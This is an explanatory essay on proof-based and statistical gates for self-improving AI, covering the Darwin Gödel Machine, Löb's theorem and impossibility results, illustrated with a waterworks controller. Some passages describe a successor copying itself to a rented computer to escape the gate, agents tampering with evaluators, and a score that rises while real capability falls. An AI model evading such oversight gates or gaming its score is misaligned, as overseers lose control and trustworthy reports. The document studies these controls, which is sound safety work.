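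The control systems are closest to the waterworks. Their proofs use the same induction that worked for the fixed pump rule, showing that if the system is in a safe state now, it will still be in one at the next step. A small learned pump controller that uses a few sensors might therefore pass a gate today. But a network with billions of weights that takes in weather forecasts and data from hundreds of sensors is far outside the competition's range. Once the nine-metre condition is written and the tank measured, the missing proof is what keeps that network from passing the gate. For this one condition, engineers could fit the guard that cuts the pump's power and prove something about the guard instead.

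Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from six image classifiers trained this way. Even so, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. One classifier labelled 57% of test pictures correctly, but its label provably stayed correct under small changes to the picture for only 35%.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. Another benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. A gate might therefore accept one successor and run out of time on another that behaves identically.

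The competition doesn't yet require tools to back a positive verdict with a proof that a separate checker could examine, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. One tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A gate that accepted such a tool's verdicts without proof would have to add the whole tool to its trusted base.

### Proofs built from explanations

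Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network works internally, and a good explanation might supply the reason that a proof needs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on one-layer transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, that takes about 16.8 million runs. If we know that the network attends mainly to the largest number and copies it, we can bound those two steps separately, which takes much less computation.

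The explanation can be imperfect. A verifier uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee or a long proof, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations.

The main obstacle is what the compact-proofs paper calls "compounding structureless errors". Each part of the network does roughly what the explanation predicts, plus a small error that follows no pattern. Suppose 1,000 parts each contribute an error of plus or minus 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs must allow for a total of 10. The paper suggests moving from worst-case guarantees to estimates of typical behaviour, but a gate that requires proof could not accept such estimates.

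Better explanations may shrink the errors. But much of a large network's behaviour may come from a vast number of weak patterns in the training data, and so have no short explanation. In that case even an excellent theorem prover would have nothing to shorten the proof with.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped that condition because they consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. Their example is giving a coding agent an extra testing tool. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the language model inside it, so the proof would again have to be about a trained network.

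The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a fixed language model run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its failed tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, followed by 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt 200. Every agent that works and can still edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The machine picks later parents from this archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

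After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the machine had not used during its search, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

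The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored below their parents. A gate that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, addresses this by judging an agent by the performance of its descendants. This measure is closer to that of the original Gödel machine, whose utility covers everything that follows a rewrite.

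Zhang and colleagues warn that changes chosen only for benchmark scores could introduce security holes or unwanted behaviour. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and did not let the agents alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The system shows that self-improvement can work without proof, but it does not show that this is safe.

### Accepting changes on statistical evidence

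*Self-Harness* (2026) is stricter and accepts an edit to an agent's surrounding software only if test results don't get worse. It adds that changes with higher stakes would need a stronger gate. One candidate is the Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues, which limits the chance of error over an entire series of changes:

P(the gate ever accepts a change that is no improvement) ≤ δ.

The gate tests each candidate against the present system on fresh examples and divides the permitted risk δ among the tests. The kth test may use

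αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. The guarantee holds even if the proposer learns from earlier results, as long as each new test is valid for its candidate.

The evidence can be expensive. Wu and colleagues give a number of examples that is enough for one simple test to detect a true gain of size μ with probability 1 − β:

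n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

The first test needs about 260 examples to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 30 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point gain, the first test needs about 236,000 examples and the tenth about 368,000. Cleverer tests can use fewer, but small improvements still take many examples to confirm.

In one set of 2,000 simulated runs, a gate that relied on quick screening accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none, but made almost nine times as many comparisons. It too can stall, since in other simulations it rejected more useful changes than a gate that allowed a 5% error on each test, and finished with lower performance as a result.

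The guarantee concerns an average score on a stated objective. Suppose the score for each day at the waterworks is 1 if everyone gets water and nothing floods, and 0 otherwise. A successor that prevents ten days of dry taps but causes one catastrophic flood improves the score. Wu and colleagues say that their result doesn't bound catastrophic losses or repair a badly chosen objective, and that a new argument is needed if the conditions of use change. The system must also be unable to tamper with the evaluator.

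Steady conditions are hard to guarantee for a self-improving system, because its actions affect the data it is judged on. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines similar gates with a fixed language model and leaves open whether the known guarantees hold under this feedback. On 52 software problems, the full system solved four more than a control version when both used one language model, and five more when both used another. But Sengupta left the statistical gate for changes to the agent's software out of these live runs because it took too long. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) assumes in some of its results that users' tasks don't depend on the agent. The waterworks program would break that assumption, because its offer of cheap water at two in the morning changed when people used water. In November 2026, *Harnesses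 That Improve Themselves* (2026) still listed verifiable safety guarantees for self-modifying code as an open research problem.

A proof gate could still use statistics. If a system completes a long run of trials without a failure, and we assume the trials were independent and representative of future use, a checker can easily verify a proof that the evidence supports a low failure rate. The hard part is then the assumption rather than the proof, so the difficulty becomes a model gap.

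### What the impossibility theorems cover

Two papers from 2026 argue that safety verification has limits that no improvement in proof search can remove. Their core theorems are much narrower than some of the conclusions drawn from them.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that no procedure can be infallible, fast and complete (certifying every safe system) for every highly capable system. For programs with unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem. For one fixed, finite machine, a procedure can reach the right answer in principle, but the worst cases may take an impractical amount of computation. No procedure can do it for all finite machines at once. A proof gate doesn't attempt this combination, because it may refuse a safe successor when it has no proof.

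The paper also considers systems that change themselves, where Φ(x) is the program that x turns into. For certain kinds of change Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. It concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change, unless the system has stopped changing in any way that matters.

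The paper's own example contradicts that conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change makes it answer only when the input is 0. The change therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict the result with certainty. However, no algorithm can decide whether a program was safe before the change.

Another of its theorems shows a serious weakness in testing. If a verifier approves any system whose outputs are correct in the finitely many cases it checks, some sequence of systems will pass at every stage while behaving badly in other cases. The theorem applies to benchmark tests like those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but not to a checker that examines a proof about a program's code. Such a proof can cover every case, as the proof for the fixed pump rule covers every possible reading.

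The second paper, Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the length of the shortest program that produces a string x, written K(x). A string of a million zeros has a low K(x), while a million random digits almost certainly have a high one. Let P(x) mean that the case described by x complies with a safety policy. The theorem states that for any sound formal system of the usual kind, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

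P(x) and K(x) > n.

If, for arbitrarily large n, there were a proof that some x cannot be produced by any program shorter than n, a short program could search for the first such proof and print the x it mentions. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large n, the program would therefore be shorter than n and still produce x, which contradicts the proof.

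Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. But the theorem rules out only proofs that a case both complies and exceeds that complexity, and the obstacle is the claim about complexity. Suppose the case is a log of a million irregular water levels, and the policy requires each to be below nine metres. The log may have no short description, but a checker can still go through it and prove that every entry complies. In general, if a computer can check whether any given case complies, then compliance can be proved in ordinary arithmetic for every compliant case, however complex.

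In practice, Hasan advises attaching a separate proof to each case instead of looking for one verifier that recognises all safe behaviour. A proof gate already works this way. A gate that refuses every successor is consistent with both papers' theorems, and so is a more useful gate that approves successors written to be easy to verify, as Steinhardt recommended. We can't tell from the theorems how many safe successors such a gate would have to turn away.

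## Does a broader definition of safety bring the self-trust barrier back?

Self-trust looks like a problem about logic, and specification like a problem about what people want. But the condition that people write into the gate also determines how much a program has to believe about its successor's reasoning. Take the proving successor, the new version of the waterworks program that will act on proofs it has not yet found. The gate could ask for either of these:

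- **Procedural condition:** the successor sends a command only when the present checker, unchanged, accepts a proof that the command achieves the goal G.
- **Outcome condition:** every command the successor sends achieves G.

These are nearly equivalent for an engineer who trusts the checker's theory, but very different for the program that has to approve the successor.

### What the parent can prove about procedure

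Suppose the successor consists of a search program, which proposes commands together with proofs, and a gate, which contains the checker and sits between the search program and the motors. The parent can prove the procedural condition in its theory T:

1. The only instruction that reaches the motors is inside the gate. The parent can see this in the code.
2. The gate uses that instruction for a command b only after the checker has accepted b.
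3. The checker accepts b only if it has received a valid proof in T of b → G. The checker is a short program that goes through a proof line by line, so T can establish this much as it establishes that merge sort sorts.
4. So for every command b, if the successor sends b, then □(b → G).

No step relies on T's theorems being true. G could be any sentence at all, and the four steps would stay the same.

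If the gate is fixed, the parent can extend the result to a line of successors. Suppose that installing a new version overwrites only the search program, and that no program can write to the memory that holds the gate. The first program's commands pass through the gate. If the nth program's commands pass through it, so do the next program's, because the installation doesn't change the gate. By induction, even the millionth program sends only commands that the original checker has accepted, and the parent doesn't need to know anything about how that program chooses them.

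The induction fails if each program carries its own gate and may replace it. The parent can still read its immediate successor's code and approve it, but it can establish only that T will contain a proof that the program after that follows the procedure. To conclude that this later program does follow the procedure, the parent would again have to infer that a statement is true because it is provable. Approvals can continue, since each version can inspect the next, as Milawa does with its checkers, but the first version can no longer guarantee the whole line of successors in advance. Amin draws this distinction between a "policy", the test that each change must pass, and a "guarantee", the property that holds after many changes.

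*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* is a working example of a fixed gate. In this 2026 paper, agents rewrite the code they use to find proofs, including code close to the scoring system. A runtime they cannot alter rechecks the original statement and the submitted proof with a trusted copy of Lean, and disregards the agents' own reports of success. It also rejects commands that could substitute an easier theorem and the placeholders that Lean allows for missing steps.

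### The line that the outcome condition adds

To prove the outcome condition, the parent needs one more line after step 4:

5. For every command b, if the successor sends b, then b → G.

Löb's theorem blocks this line. The opposite step, from a proof to the statement that a proof exists, is fairly easy. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a system can confirm that a proof of length ℓ exists with a second proof whose length is polynomial in ℓ.

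Fallenstein and Soares's attempted derivation for their agent fails at the same line. It also needs two assumptions about the environment, namely that the action installs the successor and that the new default is no worse than the old one, but Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of either.

Under the procedural condition, the designers supply this line, because they believe from outside T that its theorems are true. They do this once, when they install the gate, and it covers every later program the gate controls.

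The belief that T is sound covers more than it may appear to, because T includes a description of the tank and the pump as well as set theory. If one of T's axioms is that the pump stops at once, then believing T is sound includes believing that the real pump does so. A machine that could somehow assume its own soundness would be assuming this too.

The designers could try to write their step into the gate. Weaver considers a simple rule for this: if proving a statement A permits an action, then proving that A is provable permits it too. The rule covers cases where the proof of A is too long to write out, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the program proves "either opening the valve is safe, or it is provable that opening the valve is safe". Proving either half would permit the action, but the program has proved neither half by itself, so the rule doesn't apply.

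A similar problem arises if the permit requires every future day to be safe. The program may prove that, for each day, a proof of that day's safety exists, and still be unable to conclude that every day is safe. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of this kind can always allow that conclusion, because it could then prove its own consistency. The gate also cannot delete every mention of provability from a theorem and act on what is left, because this turns some true statements into false ones. These failures led Weaver to the notion of assertibility.

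### When the parent has to design a gate

A system that keeps improving may eventually need a better gate, either because the checker has a bug, as Lean's did in July 2026, or because its theory is too weak for the proofs people want. Whoever approves the new gate has to judge whether what it accepts will be true. If the parent approves it, the parent must make this judgment, which the designers made for the earlier gate.

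How serious this objection is depends on the new gate's logic. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built new checkers and proved that whatever these accept is true. The checkers deal with formulas made of true-or-false variables, and one of the theorems is

accepted ⟹ the input encodes a formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the logic of such formulas is far weaker than the logic the agents used for their proof. A parent could approve such a gate in the same way, but a successor that relied only on that gate could prove much less than its parent.

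The same project shows that "act only when the checker accepts" is itself a specification that people can get wrong. Mutation testing, which deliberately introduces errors into a program, swapped two exit commands in a checker. The altered checker passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem had covered the checker's decision but not the message that reported it. In the repaired version, the code that prints "verified" cannot pass verification without the soundness claim.

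If the new gate uses the same logic as the old one, the parent can use Milawa's method and prove that the new checker accepts nothing that was unprovable before. If the new gate uses a stronger logic, the parent has to believe something it cannot prove. In the discussion of *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, one commenter considers an agent that uses a logic L and also believes that L is sound. The commenter objects that the agent is then using a larger system, L′, and trusts L but not L′, so it can trust others who use L but not others who share its belief in L. A reply points out that the successor doesn't need this belief, because the agent only has to trust the successor's proofs in L.

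Both comments seem right, but they apply to different successors. L is enough for a successor that only runs pumps. A successor that must approve a further successor by its outcomes also needs the belief, so the first agent would have to trust L′, which restarts the ladder of theories.

So the objection works against a system meant to take over all of its own oversight, but it is much weaker if people keep control of the gate. Moser and colleagues note that their impossibility theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they don't constrain a gate that consults a human. The reader who suggested a fixed level to Demski in the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* thought the Löbian obstacle was important for self-improvement all the way to superintelligence, but preferred research that avoids it where the aim is more limited.

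*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* describes two other restrictions. Designers can limit the system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, which avoids the paper's impossibility result for self-changing systems but rules out some improvements. Or they can make the system stop after every change and wait for a new certificate. The town's program would then be out of service each time it improved, and according to the paper, there is no general guarantee that the recertification would be correct.

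### The price of saying more

The procedural condition is easy to prove because it requires so little. A successor that floods the town satisfies it if the checker accepted a proof based on a faulty model. The outcome condition covers what the townspeople care about, as far as G expresses it, but it requires trust in proofs that nobody has written yet.

Self-trust becomes necessary when nothing the parent can inspect now is enough to ensure the outcome. "Run the water supply better than the old program" is an example, since only the successor's own judgement can bring it about. "The water never rises above nine metres" is also an outcome, but with the fixed guard on the pump's power, the parent can prove it for any successor. The length of the condition doesn't make the difference, since the G inside the checker can be as detailed as anyone can make it without lengthening the proof of the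 procedural condition.

| What the gate certifies | What the parent relies on | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passed the fixed checker | The gate's code and hardware | Whether the commands do any good |
| The water stays below nine metres because a guard cuts the power | The guard and the model of the tank | Supply, water quality, cost |
| Every command achieves G | The soundness of the successor's theory, including its model | Whatever G omits |

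This exchange applies only to what the gate certifies by itself. When the designers add their belief in T to the procedural condition, they reach the conclusion in the last row without any machine proving it, but they remain responsible for T and for the gate.

Some conditions are broader than the procedural condition but do not cover every goal that people might write. They include claims that a computer can check at each moment, which Fallenstein's endless sequence of theories can handle.

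Even under the procedural condition, the gate has to apply different tests to pump commands and to new programs, because the obstacle would return if the gate required a proof that installing a proving successor achieves G. Somebody therefore has to define what counts as installing a successor. Fallenstein and Soares avoid drawing this line and treat self-modification like any other action, partly because a future system might be spread over many computers. If the waterworks program rents a computer elsewhere and starts a copy of itself there, the copy's commands may never pass through the gate.

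The gate is also a physical object. If it stands in a basement and G doesn't mention the basement, the checker could accept a proof for a command that floods the basement. The induction along the line of successors assumed that the gate stays in place, which is a claim about the physical world as well as about code.

### Do probabilities escape the exchange?

A gate might require only that the successor's commands probably achieve G. Because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, a parent could assign its successor a high chance of success without first proving that every possible command is safe.

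The parent still has to judge reasoning that hasn't happened yet. In the theorems of Demski and colleagues, this judgment is faith in joint argmax, the agent's confidence in choices it has yet to work out. *Tiling Without Omniscience* allows a small error in that confidence, but the error must be small in every situation that a self-modification could affect, not just on average. Suppose a waterworks program correctly judges how well it will handle ordinary days but greatly underestimates how well it will handle a drought. That one misjudgment is enough to make it prefer rewriting its drought response now, before it has seen the drought.

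That reason disappears only if the error shrinks as the agent learns. Experience can shrink it for situations that come up often, but helps much less with rare ones such as a once-in-a-century flood, where a broad definition of safety matters most. Probability therefore eases the trade-off by letting a parent approve a successor on well-founded confidence instead of proof. A parent can reach that confidence about more successors, but the broader the outcome, the more it has to know about how its successor will reason.

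Moser and colleagues found that making the gate itself random does not help either. Randomness may prevent a proposer from predicting the verdict on a particular candidate, but it doesn't increase what the gate can decide, because a deterministic program could simulate all the possible coin flips and take the majority verdict.

### One without the other

Suppose the specification were perfect. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives an example with an unambiguous requirement that a certain safe stay shut. A plan searches for a certificate, issued under the gate's rulebook, that the plan itself never opens the safe, and it opens the safe if it finds one.

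As with the candidate that runs a copy of its own gate, approving the plan would make the approval wrong, so a gate with a sound rulebook refuses and the safe stays shut. The gate can prove that the plan opens the safe only if the gate finds a certificate, but it can't conclude that the safe stays shut without a proof that its rulebook is sound. Time limits make the question decidable, but if plans may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must take about T steps on some of them.

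Even with a perfect measure of improvement, a proof gate misses infinitely many real improvements, according to Moser and colleagues. Proving that a new program is better requires proving that the old one falls short, which it may do by running forever. No procedure can confirm this for every program that runs forever.

These are all stalls, but a perfect specification would still be very useful. The gate could use it for sorting routines and fixed controllers, which don't involve self-trust, and inside a fixed checker for a whole line of proving successors. If the designers were right to believe T, every command that passed would then be safe in the sense people intended.

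Perfect self-trust combined with a wrong specification is more dangerous. Moser and colleagues construct a simple case in which a program can solve all 20 tasks on a test, but so slowly that it misses the time limit and scores zero. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another. After ten updates, the score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate assesses the score correctly every time, and no update refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

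If each AI in a chain used proof to approve its successor by the same faulty score, the Löbian obstacle might stop the decline at the first replacement. Perfect self-trust would remove that accidental protection and let every version approve the next. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Somebody has to decide to run those longer tests, which is easier if they remember that the limit was there only to keep the tests short.
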